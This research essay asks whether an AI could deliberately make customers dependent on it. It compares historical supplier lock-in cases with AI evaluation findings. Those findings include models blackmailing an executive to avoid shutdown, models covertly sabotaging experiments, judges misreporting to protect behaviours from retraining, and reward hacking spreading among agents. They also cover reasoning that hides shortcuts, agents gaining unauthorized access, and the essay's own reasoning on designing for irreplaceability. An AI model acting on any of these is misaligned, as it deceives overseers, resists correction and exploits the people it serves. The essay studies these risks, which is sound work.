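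Tinley never had to expose himself by making a demand, because each repair looked like ordinary paid work. But the scheme only worked while he did all the repairs, and it collapsed when he was out of town and somebody else had to do one. An AI would not be away like this, so its customer might have to deliberately give a repair to someone else to uncover a similar scheme.

### The trains that would not start

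In 2017 the Polish manufacturer Newag delivered 11 of its Impuls trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway. When the trains needed a major service in 2021, Newag bid for the work but lost to an independent workshop, SPS. Newag gives its account of what followed in *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is Polish rail safe?", 2025). By April 2022, seven months after SPS signed the contract, the trains would not start. The railway asked Newag for a quote to diagnose one train, and SPS asked for a quote to start another.

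SPS also hired experts from Dragon Sector, a group of Polish hackers, who copied the software from the trains' control computers and worked out what it did. They concluded that somebody had deliberately programmed the trains to lock up. Woźniak's *Newag admits* describes several triggers, such as standing still for more than 21 days or being at certain GPS locations, including independent workshops. One train locked itself every year on November 21 and December 21, and unlocked on the first of the following month. An independent workshop had been due to service that train in November 2021. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* describes another lock, triggered by replacement parts without a manufacturer-approved serial number. Poland's national computer emergency team considered Dragon Sector's conclusions trustworthy.

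Newag denies building any such locks. It argues it had no motive, since maintenance is only about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage the reputation it needs to sell new trains. It blames SPS for taking on the work without the necessary software, license and skills. In 2023 it also suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software. But in its later lawsuit, Newag says that Dragon Sector installed no modified software, so the group can hardly have added the locks.

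The argument about motive is reasonable, and it resembles the objection that an AI with many customers would risk too much by exploiting one of them. But it assumes that exposure would seriously harm the company. The accusations, whether or not they are true, did not stop public buyers from choosing Newag. In January 2026, two years after the accusations became public, another Polish region ordered seven more Impuls trains for 382.6 million zlotys, according to Railway News' *Newag Secures PLN 382.6M Order For 7 EMUs From Lesser Poland* (2026).

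In Warsaw, Newag sued SPS and the Dragon Sector experts for almost 6 million zlotys (about 1.4 million euros). *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that SPS prepared a counterclaim for the time its customers' trains had been out of use, and that prosecutors and the competition authority had taken up the case. Newag says the competition authority declined in 2022 to open proceedings because it considered the complaint a private dispute. When the copyright trial opened in August 2024, the judge refused Newag's request to hold it behind closed doors. No court is known to have ruled on who wrote the locks.

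One issue in the lawsuit is whether a customer may inspect software it depends on. The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program, which means reconstructing readable code from it, to correct errors. Newag replies that Dragon Sector corrected no errors, because it unlocked the trains by changing stored settings without changing the program. Woźniak compares this to saying that a mechanic who tightened one screw had no need to understand the engine.

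Dragon Sector left the program alone because changing it would have required a new safety certification before the trains could legally run. The experts therefore did not repair the train with the yearly locks, although they knew exactly what was wrong with it. A utility could face the same obstacle with its grid software, because sensible rules might delay a repair by anyone but the original supplier.

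Newag has asked the authorities to require seals on the connectors that technicians use to diagnose trains. Seals might well prevent dangerous tampering, but they would also make a hidden lock harder to find.

### Why the Post Office still uses Horizon

The British Post Office uses Horizon, a system run by the Japanese company Fujitsu, for its branches' sales and accounts. Horizon made it look as if money was missing from branches, and between 1999 and 2015 courts wrongly convicted hundreds of branch managers, as Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* recounts. The Post Office settled a lawsuit by branch managers for £57.75 million in 2019 but was still using Horizon in 2026, so its dependence lasted without anyone needing to plant a fault in the system.

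In 2013, the Post Office began trying to replace Fujitsu with IBM and several other suppliers, but it canceled the plan in 2015. A former Post Office manager told the public inquiry into the scandal that there had been concerns about cost and timing. Computer Weekly's *Post Office paid IBM millions when it ended proposed contract* quotes an anonymous source who had heard that Fujitsu was lobbying the Post Office's chief executive every week to drop the plan. This secondhand account from one person is weak evidence.

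Later attempts also failed. The Post Office tried to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centers to the cloud but gave up, citing "fundamental technical challenges" in its *Extension of Horizon Data Centre Operations and Central Network Services* (2023). It also tried to build its own replacement. Government reviewers rated that project "currently unachievable" after its budget had grown from £180 million to £1.1 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued*. The Post Office later abandoned the project, having kept extending Fujitsu's contract in the meantime.

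| Agreed | What the extension covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Support until March 2024, with an optional extra year | £42.5 million |
| April 2023 | Data centers and networks until March 2024 | £16.5 million |
| November 2023 | Data centers and networks until March 2025 | About £36 million |
| November 2024 | All services until March 2026 | £63 million |
| November 2025 | All services until March 2027 | £41 million |

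These extensions cost about £199 million. In *IT services* (2021), the Post Office justified the first by saying that no other company was technically able to provide the service. Its *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025) gives much the same reason for the latest. Horizon combines five systems, including banking and mail, and is written in outdated versions of its programming languages. The Post Office originally valued the whole contract at about £847 million, and it has now reached £2.479 billion.

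Fujitsu was very well placed to exploit this, but its recent prices show little sign that it did. The November 2024 extension included £42 million for a year of services and £21 million for upgrades. The extension a year later cost £41 million in total, including £3 million for upgrades.

Fujitsu wanted to end its Horizon contract with the Post Office. When the Post Office asked in November 2023 about extending it for up to five more years, Fujitsu (2023) urged it to replace Horizon as early as it could, because the equipment was aging and people who understood the system were hard to find. *Letter from Paul Patterson to Owen Woodley* (Patterson, 2024), written by the head of Fujitsu in Europe, says the company "does not wish to extend the contract". A reluctant supplier can sometimes get better terms. The November 2024 extension, as the Post Office described it, released Fujitsu from supporting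 prosecutions and other court cases, but after the scandal the Post Office may have been just as glad to end that work.

Fujitsu's clearest use of leverage came before the Post Office depended on Horizon. In 1998, after a meeting with Fujitsu executives, the British embassy in Tokyo warned the government that canceling the contract could cost jobs and trade. That pressure came from Fujitsu's wider importance to the British economy, much as large banks influenced governments during the financial crisis because of their importance to the economy.

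The Post Office has now hired the consulting firm Accenture to take over Horizon while other companies help build its successor. TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* put the planned value of the takeover contract at £322.8 million over five years, with extensions possible until June 2033. The Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*, published in 2026, said the schedule for the new system was still being worked out.

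Leaving Fujitsu has already made the Post Office more dependent on Accenture. In February 2026 it gave Accenture a further contract to run its back-office systems, worth £54 million according to The Stack's *Accenture wins competition-free £54m from Post Office*. The Post Office didn't open that contract to competition either, saying that only Accenture could do the work safely while preparing the systems for another supplier.

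### A famous case that may not have happened

Economists' best-known example of hold-up comes from the American car industry. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at Fisher's costs plus 17.6%. Demand for closed cars then grew much faster than either company expected. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978) that Fisher took advantage of this by charging a price that no longer made sense at such volumes and refusing to build its plants next to those of General Motors. General Motors solved the problem in 1926 by buying the rest of Fisher Body.

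The pricing rule makes the story plausible because it gave Fisher little reason to cut costs. A body that cost $100 to make earned Fisher $17.60, while one that cost $150 earned $26.40.

Ronald Coase examined the history in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000) and concluded that the hold-up never took place. Fisher had built plants near General Motors' plants, and the Fisher brothers worked closely with its management. General Motors had also owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, so it would have had a claim to 60 cents of every extra dollar of profit Fisher made by overcharging it. Klein continued to defend a version of the original account.

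The dispute shows how hard it is to infer a supplier's motives from an arrangement that favors it. High costs and badly placed plants could have come from the contract's incentives, ordinary business judgment, or a plan to exploit General Motors. Economists with access to court testimony and company records could not agree on the cause, or even on where the plants were. An investigator asking why an AI chose an intricate design might have the AI's working notes, but could not be sure that they recorded the real reason.

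### When governments cut off supplies

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the classic account of how a government can turn trade into power. Hirschman described two ways that trade benefits a powerful country. The country obtains goods that make it stronger, which Hirschman called the supply effect, and it gains influence over any partner that would suffer if the trade stopped. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's, so ending that trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany.

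Hirschman described how a government could deepen such dependence by trading with small, poor countries and paying more for their exports than anyone else would. Exporters who could not get the same price elsewhere would then press their own government to stay on good terms with the buyer. An AI supplier that charged less than its rivals could win over a utility's managers in much the same way.

In 1978 Hirschman criticized the book for neglecting how dependent countries respond. A dependent country thinks about the relationship far more than the dominant one does, so it may try much harder to escape. Russia's use of its gas exports is a good test of this idea.

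Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. That year its state-owned exporter, Gazprom, met its long-term contracts but sold little extra gas, while its European storage sites ran low. Russia wanted Germany to approve a new pipeline, Nord Stream 2. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia demanded that buyers pay through a new system that converted their money into rubles, and it cut off Poland, Bulgaria and several other customers that refused. The wholesale price of gas in Europe rose from around 20 euros per megawatt-hour at the start of 2021 to above 300 euros in August 2022.

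Russia obtained fairly little for this. Several large energy companies accepted the payment system, but Germany suspended approval of Nord Stream 2, and the EU kept its sanctions and went on arming Ukraine. Gazprom said it had reduced deliveries through Nord Stream 1 because a turbine was stuck in Canada, where it had been sent for maintenance. Canada made an exception to its sanctions so that the turbine could be returned, but Gazprom objected to the paperwork and cut deliveries further. This gave governments that had hoped to restore the gas supply little reason to make further concessions.

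By 2025 Russia's share of EU gas imports had fallen to about 13%, and EU governments and lawmakers had agreed to end the remaining imports by late 2027. The exit cost European governments hundreds of billions of euros, which they spent to protect households and companies from high prices. Gazprom also suffered, reporting in 2023 its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

China has had more success with rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, electronics and weapons. In September 2010 Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near disputed islands. Reports soon followed that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan, which got about 90% of its supply from China. Japan released the captain within days. This is often called a successful use of leverage, but China denied imposing an embargo and was also pressuring Japan in other ways. Alastair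 Iain Johnston, in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013), found no clear sign of an embargo in Japanese import figures.

China had also cut its export quotas for all countries that year, and many rare earth prices rose about tenfold by mid-2011. Japan responded by building stockpiles, using less of the metals and helping to finance an Australian producer. Japan's dependence on China fell to about 60% within a decade. But prices dropped soon after the 2011 rise, which made it hard for new suppliers to survive, and the main American producer went bankrupt in 2015.

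In 2025 China still refined about 90% of the world's rare earths. That April, in response to new American tariffs, it began requiring export licenses for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Some car factories stopped work for lack of parts, and the European price of dysprosium, used in heat-resistant magnets, roughly tripled within weeks. In the summer the United States lifted recent restrictions on selling China ethane and chip-design software. In October China announced much broader controls, then agreed three weeks later to suspend them for a year. In the same deal the United States halved a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands more companies.

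These were real concessions on matters other than rare earths, although several only undid measures the United States had taken weeks or months earlier. China gave something in return, including a promise to buy American soybeans. The United States has since put public money into its own magnet industry, but one of the main new factories was not due to open until 2028. Despite the 2010 warning, American companies had not paid for a fallback during the fifteen years when Chinese supplies were cheap and reliable.

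### What carries over to AI

| Case | Was the dependence intended? | What the supplier got | How it came to light | How long exit took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinley and Siemens | Yes | Paid repair work | Staff opened the files while Tinley was away | Short once Siemens had the password |
| Newag trains | Dragon Sector says so, Newag denies it | Requests for paid help | A rival workshop hired experts | Under a year to free the trains from SPS's contract |
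| Horizon | No sign of a plan | About £199 million in extensions since 2021 | Public inquiry and contract notices | Unfinished after 13 years |
| Fisher Body | Disputed | Disputed | Economists studied the contract and merger | Seven years, ending in a merger |
| Russian gas | Partly | Its payment terms and, briefly, very high prices | Open cuts in supply | Mostly two years, the rest planned by late 2027 |
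| Rare earths, 2010 | Partly, through industrial policy | Possibly the captain's release | Press reports | Japan only partly left, over a decade |
| Rare earths, 2025 | Partly, through industrial policy | Lower tariffs and looser export rules | Public announcement | Unfinished |

Customers took longest to leave when they depended on a complex system or on scarce industrial capacity. Tinley's code could be removed, and Dragon Sector could reset most of the locked trains, because the underlying systems worked. Horizon has no such hidden obstacle to remove. The comparison is rough, since a national network of 11,500 branches is much harder to migrate than a few spreadsheets. It still suggests that an AI trying to make itself hard to replace would do better with an intricate design than with a planted fault. It also suggests that a utility could be just as stuck with an AI that never intended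 to be hard to replace.

Open demands brought larger gains than secret faults, but they also gave customers a reason to leave. The Russian case supports the argument that an AI would lose much of its position by making a demand. The rare earth cases weaken that argument, because even a clearly warned customer may not pay for a fallback once the crisis has passed. A utility that got its power back might likewise promise to train new engineers and then cut the training from its next budget.

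Fujitsu's reluctance points to the risk that a supplier may want to stop providing a service, even if it has no demands to make. AI developers regularly retire old models, and a customer whose systems worked only with one of those models could have to ask for an extension, as the Post Office did.

Other features of these cases apply less well to AI. Tinley could go to prison, and Newag has a share price and a reputation to protect, while it is unclear what penalty would deter a misaligned AI. An AI could also serve thousands of customers at once, which would let it collect many small gains like Tinley's but would also give customers more chances to compare experiences. One Polish railway became suspicious partly because only the Impuls trains, out of the 23 types of vehicle it operated, behaved this way. The suppliers wanted money, contracts or political concessions. None was trying to escape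 oversight, so their behavior is weak evidence about how an AI would bargain to do so.

The list also omits undiscovered schemes. Siemens found Tinley's code because he took a trip out of town, and other contractors may have planted code that was never found. If a planted fault had a 10% chance of discovery each year, 59% of such faults would still be secret after five years. The most skillful schemes would be the least likely to appear in any history. The list is biased in the other direction too, because the news rarely covers suppliers that could have exploited their customers but chose not to. The cases can therefore show that suppliers sometimes use dependence as leverage, but not how often they do.

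## Whether today's AI systems behave in the ways the threat requires

Researchers can study AI systems more directly than suppliers of trains or gas, because they can put a model in the same situation hundreds of times. A deliberate plan to create dependence would require an AI to care about long-term results, foresee them, keep its goal when a newer version replaces it, hide its motive, and use the leverage it gains. The best-known experiments concern the last step, using leverage.

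### Blackmail in a simulated company

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 AI models from several developers, giving each one control of an email account at a fictional company and a goal such as serving American interests. The emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. The model could accept the shutdown or threaten to expose him. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

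Some models gave reasons that closely match the theory of instrumental convergence. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that called blackmail an ethical gray area but went ahead because "being decommissioned would permanently end" its ability to serve American interests.

The setting was very artificial. Anthropic wrote the scenario to leave the model few ways other than blackmail to pursue its goal, and put the threat and the secret in the same inbox. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point was to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". The results are still good evidence that models of that generation would sometimes use leverage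 they happened to find, but none of those models had to create the leverage or wait years for it to grow.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real incident that involved less leverage. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Matplotlib did not depend on the agent, so the agent had nothing to withhold and could only try to embarrass him.

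### What training changed

Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came mainly from gaps in safety training. Anthropic had taught its Claude 4 models to behave well in conversations but given them almost no safety training in using tools such as email. A model apparently treated Kyle's messages as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs often do in science fiction. If so, the finding is mildly reassuring about the risk of long-term plans. A model that starts playing a role when events turn dramatic could do real harm during a blackout, but it would not have spent six years quietly preparing for one.

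Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. The model's average rate of misbehavior on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set. The researchers got the same result with one twenty-eighth as much data using conversations in which an AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

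The Next Web (2026) reported in May that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on Anthropic's test, the best possible result. But a perfect score does not necessarily mean that a model will behave well in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero after training on scenarios that resembled the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

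Creating dependence would probably look very different from blackmail. For example, an AI could advise a utility to let a rival's contract expire, which would save the utility money and threaten nobody. Training in ethical reasoning might carry over to such cases better than training on examples of resisting blackmail, but the three tests cannot show whether it does. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behavior that their tests miss.

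### Restraint and secrecy

An AI that planned to make people depend on it would have to work under monitoring for years without revealing its motive. According to Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google tested the model in situations built to tempt it into sabotaging safety monitoring, and it did not. In rare cases during training, the model tried to game its grading. This is weak evidence of a long-term plan, since gaming a grade brings an immediate reward. It is a better reason to be cautious about the sabotage test result, because a model that games its grading might also behave well in a safety test to score well.

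The same model showed less restraint under different instructions. When the safety company Trajectory Labs gave about 40 Gemini 4 Argon agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, the agents tried to get unauthorized access to a real research organization's systems and shared methods with one another, according to IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news report. But they were pursuing an assigned task, so the test is weak evidence about whether the model has goals of its own.

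Lynch and colleagues looked for conflicts between a model's own views and its instructions. In a simulated AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. It mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of the 20 runs, more often than any other model. Ten other models never acted secretly in 20 runs each, although that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 14% for each model.

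Many of those models interfered openly instead. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team. A model that discloses its interference is badly suited to a plan that depends on secrecy. It could still be hard to replace, but its owner would at least know that it would overrule people.

Developers who train a model to stop writing about bad motives cannot safely assume that the motives are gone. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Penalizing any mention of a preference for intricate designs might likewise remove the mentions without removing the preference.

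### Long tasks and long plans

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the most widely used measure of how long a task an AI can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined this "time horizon" as the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

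The six years in the grid case are about 12,000 working hours. If the time horizon kept doubling at the same rate, it would grow from 27 hours to 12,000 in about two years and eight months. An AI with that time horizon might still be unable to carry out a six-year plan, and today's AI systems might already be able to begin one.

The time horizon measures an amount of work, but a plan for dependence involves little work and a lot of waiting. Choosing an intricate design over a simple one might take an afternoon, which is well within current models' abilities. The AI would not have to do anything while the engineers retired, but it would have to act on the same aim whenever an opportunity came up, over years of unrelated jobs and without reminders. A model can complete a 27-hour programming task without that ability, because the instructions state the goal.

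The plan also requires the AI system to predict whether a utility will replace its engineers. AI systems improve fastest at work that a computer can check, and METR found them weaker at work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that a model may be worse at prediction than its programming ability implies, though neither task is much like predicting a utility's staffing.

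Estimates for long tasks are also imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR had very few long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take people.

### Whether an aim survives a change of model

The grid AI would also need to care what its successors do, since it might no longer be running when the grid failed. Lynch and colleagues found some evidence that models can care about this. They showed AI models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction, for example to help maintain a mass surveillance system, and asked them whether Claude had complied.

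The researchers then varied what they told the judges about how their answers would be used. When told that a "no" would help train such refusals out of later models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer 74% of the time, compared with 3% when told that a "yes" would do so. Other Claude models followed a similar pattern, and some wrote that they wanted to protect the refusals. Models from other developers gave wrong answers much less often, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to hold strongly. Stricter instructions greatly reduced the errors.

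These Claude models broke a rule to influence how later models would behave, and a plan spanning several models requires that kind of concern. But they were defending a moral position, which doesn't show that they would want a later model to have power over a utility. The experiment's instructions also stated the effect on later models, while the grid AI would have to work out for itself how its choice of design would affect its successors.

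An aim could also pass to a new model through written records. In the simulated laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro learned from old messages that it had supposedly objected to the experiment, and it adopted the objection. The researchers had written those messages to present a clear conflict, and ordinary notes may be much less effective at passing on an aim. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that AI programming agents that had seen a teammate cheat successfully on one problem cheated on the next in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no earlier work. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent continued from the first agent's notes, with figures of 39% and 32%.

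### Imitation among many copies

Vaid's study is also the best evidence on whether many AI agents might act together. It consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was faulty. The agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions prohibited.

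In the first experiment, only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. Agents copied the same cheat less often when the record marked it as rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

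Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbors. One agent in each network always cheated. Three rounds after the others first saw its work, 30% of agents were cheating, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

Copying of this kind differs from a shared plan, which agents could carry out without seeing one another's work and would have little reason to abandon because an honest agent warned them. Agents with such a plan would also keep cheating when the problem changed, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule when Vaid gave the networks a second problem. A plan to make utilities dependent would be harder still to carry out, since copies working for different utilities would have to pursue the same aim without exposing one another.

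OpenAI's internal agents communicated and collaborated before they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*. Cooperating on one operation is much easier than keeping to a plan for years, but the incident weakens the assumption that copies of an AI system will always act separately.

Imitation might create dependence even without a plan. Suppose one agent writes control software for a utility that passes every test but is very hard for anyone else to maintain. If other agents can see that the utility accepted it, they may copy the approach for other customers. An investigator who found similar designs at twenty utilities might reasonably suspect a scheme, although each agent had only followed an example that seemed to work. This is an extrapolation from Vaid, who studied cheating on a single kind of programming problem.

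### The missing test of engineered dependence

None of these experiments tests whether a model will make itself harder to replace or create a later need for its own help. The closest is a scenario that Kutasov and colleagues used in training, in which an AI assesses damage to fishing boats. A comparison will decide whether it or a rival called NeptunAI handles all future repairs in the region. In emails, staff suggest sabotaging NeptunAI, whose hurried inspections have missed serious problems. Sabotage would remove the customer's alternative, and the AI could justify it as keeping sailors safe.

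In the published transcript, the AI decides against sabotage. But the researchers filtered out transcripts in which an AI gave in to temptation, so this one cannot show how often a model would refuse. Sabotaging a rival is also much easier to recognize as wrong than choosing an intricate design.

A direct test could adapt the experiment with the judges, which changed the consequences of an answer but not the correct answer. Researchers could ask a model to write a utility's control software many times, always requiring that outside engineers be able to maintain it. In half the runs they would tell the model that it would get the repair work, and in the other half that another supplier would. Engineers who did not know what the model had been told would then try to repair the same fault in each version. If repairs consistently took longer when the model had been told it would get the work,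 that would be evidence that the model was designing for its own benefit.

Such a test would need many runs to detect a weak preference. Suppose the model produced hard-to-repair software in 60% of runs when it expected to be given the repair work and in 50% when it did not. Researchers would need nearly 400 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and with only 20 of each they would usually miss it. With the same preference across 5,000 customers, about 500 more would receive software that others would struggle to repair.

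## How hard present dependence on AI would be to reverse

A bank can use AI all day without depending on it much. If its staff could go back to last year's software tomorrow, losing the AI would mainly slow the bank down, and a supplier that threatened to withdraw it could not demand much. Leverage depends on how bad the fallback is and how long people would need to improve it, and the many available figures on AI adoption don't measure either.

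### British banks and their suppliers

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 86% of firms used AI, as Jakubowski reported in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). The figure was 75% in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and 58% in 2022.

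Most of these firms have kept people in charge of important decisions. In the new survey, 80% had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them much autonomy, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report. Fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year, and large firms such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs do not let AI decide trades. A bank whose traders still make the decisions could keep trading if it lost its AI.

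However, a person who approves an AI's work may be a weaker fallback than one who does the work alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among cancers that the AI missed, the readers typically caught 71% working alone and 39% with the AI's help. The researchers had included many AI errors in the test, so the drop in ordinary practice may be much smaller. But a bank that counts its human approvers as a fallback should find out how they perform without the AI's suggestions.

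The survey's figures on suppliers are more worrying than its figures on use. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems firms consider most important, as Wraight reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Three companies account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems well, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网. A firm that doesn't understand a system will struggle to estimate how long replacing it would take.

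Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and their answers were self-reported. A firm's opinion of its own fallback is weak evidence until the firm has tested that fallback. European Union rules already reflect this by requiring financial firms to have exit plans for technology services and to test them, as *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* notes.

### Working code that nobody can maintain

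Programmers have handed over more of their work than bankers have. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people from 12 organizations who build software agents, which are AI systems that write, test and repair code with little supervision. The interviews ran from February to May 2026 and were followed by a survey with 80 valid responses. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees used such agents in their daily work. One had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines of code in six months without writing any of them.

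Lyu and colleagues say a team takes on "comprehension debt" when it accepts working code before anyone can explain, change and maintain it safely. The team knows it will need this understanding later but puts off acquiring it because the code runs.

The volume of code is one cause. One builder recalled that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, so people had started to give up reading them. At another organization, AI-generated code was on course to grow from about 4 million lines a year to 15 million a month. The code can also be hard to follow. Agents tend to add new conditions and helper functions to existing code instead of reorganizing it, and one builder found 1,000 duplicated lines alongside an unused function. Deadlines are another cause, and one builder kept going despite being sure that the AI's code contained a "landmine".

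Some teams respond by handing maintenance back to AI. When a bug appears in code that nobody understands, they ask an agent to fix it, then run tests to check that everything else still works. Lyu and colleagues point out that this works around the debt without reducing it and makes the team more dependent on AI. In their survey, 53.9% of respondents rated the practice effective, the lowest share for any of the twelve practices covered. The survey did not measure how many teams maintain code this way.

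A higher rating would hardly reassure anyone worried about dependence. A team that finds AI maintenance excellent has less reason to keep people who understand the code than one that finds it unreliable. If it lets them go, it could end up in the same position as the utility without any AI having planned it.

These teams need a capable agent, but not necessarily the one that wrote the code. With good tests, a rival's agent could often make the same repair. Unwritten knowledge is harder to replace. One builder said that the reasons for many design choices exist only in developers' heads, so a person has to ask a colleague, which an AI cannot do. Once that colleague has left, a new employee has no better access to those reasons than a new AI does.

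Another response is for the team to preserve the specifications, tests and tools instead of the code, and have an AI regenerate the program whenever it needs a new version. In the survey, 67.1% of respondents thought this was effective. It should make changing suppliers much easier, because another company's AI could work from the same specifications, but it doesn't help a team that has to work without AI altogether.

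Most interviewees worked for large technology companies, and people who build agents probably use them more than other programmers do. A utility's software team may be years behind, which would give the utility time to avoid the same debt.

### Whether skills fade

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centers introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not on others. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before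 and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, but the study has weaknesses. It did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the result. It also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. However, the later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, and this makes the result more convincing.

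*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also argues that a genuine loss of skill is difficult to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in the average number of adenomas per examination. This objection seems weaker than the others. The average fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, which is nearly the same proportional drop as in the main result. Chance could explain the fall, but it is not evidence that the doctors' skills were intact.

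A Norwegian trial offers a better test of whether such a loss lasts. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
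|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after it stopped using AI. Among experienced doctors, the result is consistent with a modest loss but not with one as large as the Polish study's best estimate, though the two studies measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss could wear off once doctors stop using AI.

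That would mean a hospital could rebuild its fallback by having doctors work without AI for a while. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Some of the inexperienced doctors did only a handful of examinations in the last phase. All the doctors in both studies also kept performing colonoscopies themselves, with AI helping with one part of the job, so they got practice that an engineer who hands over the whole job does not.

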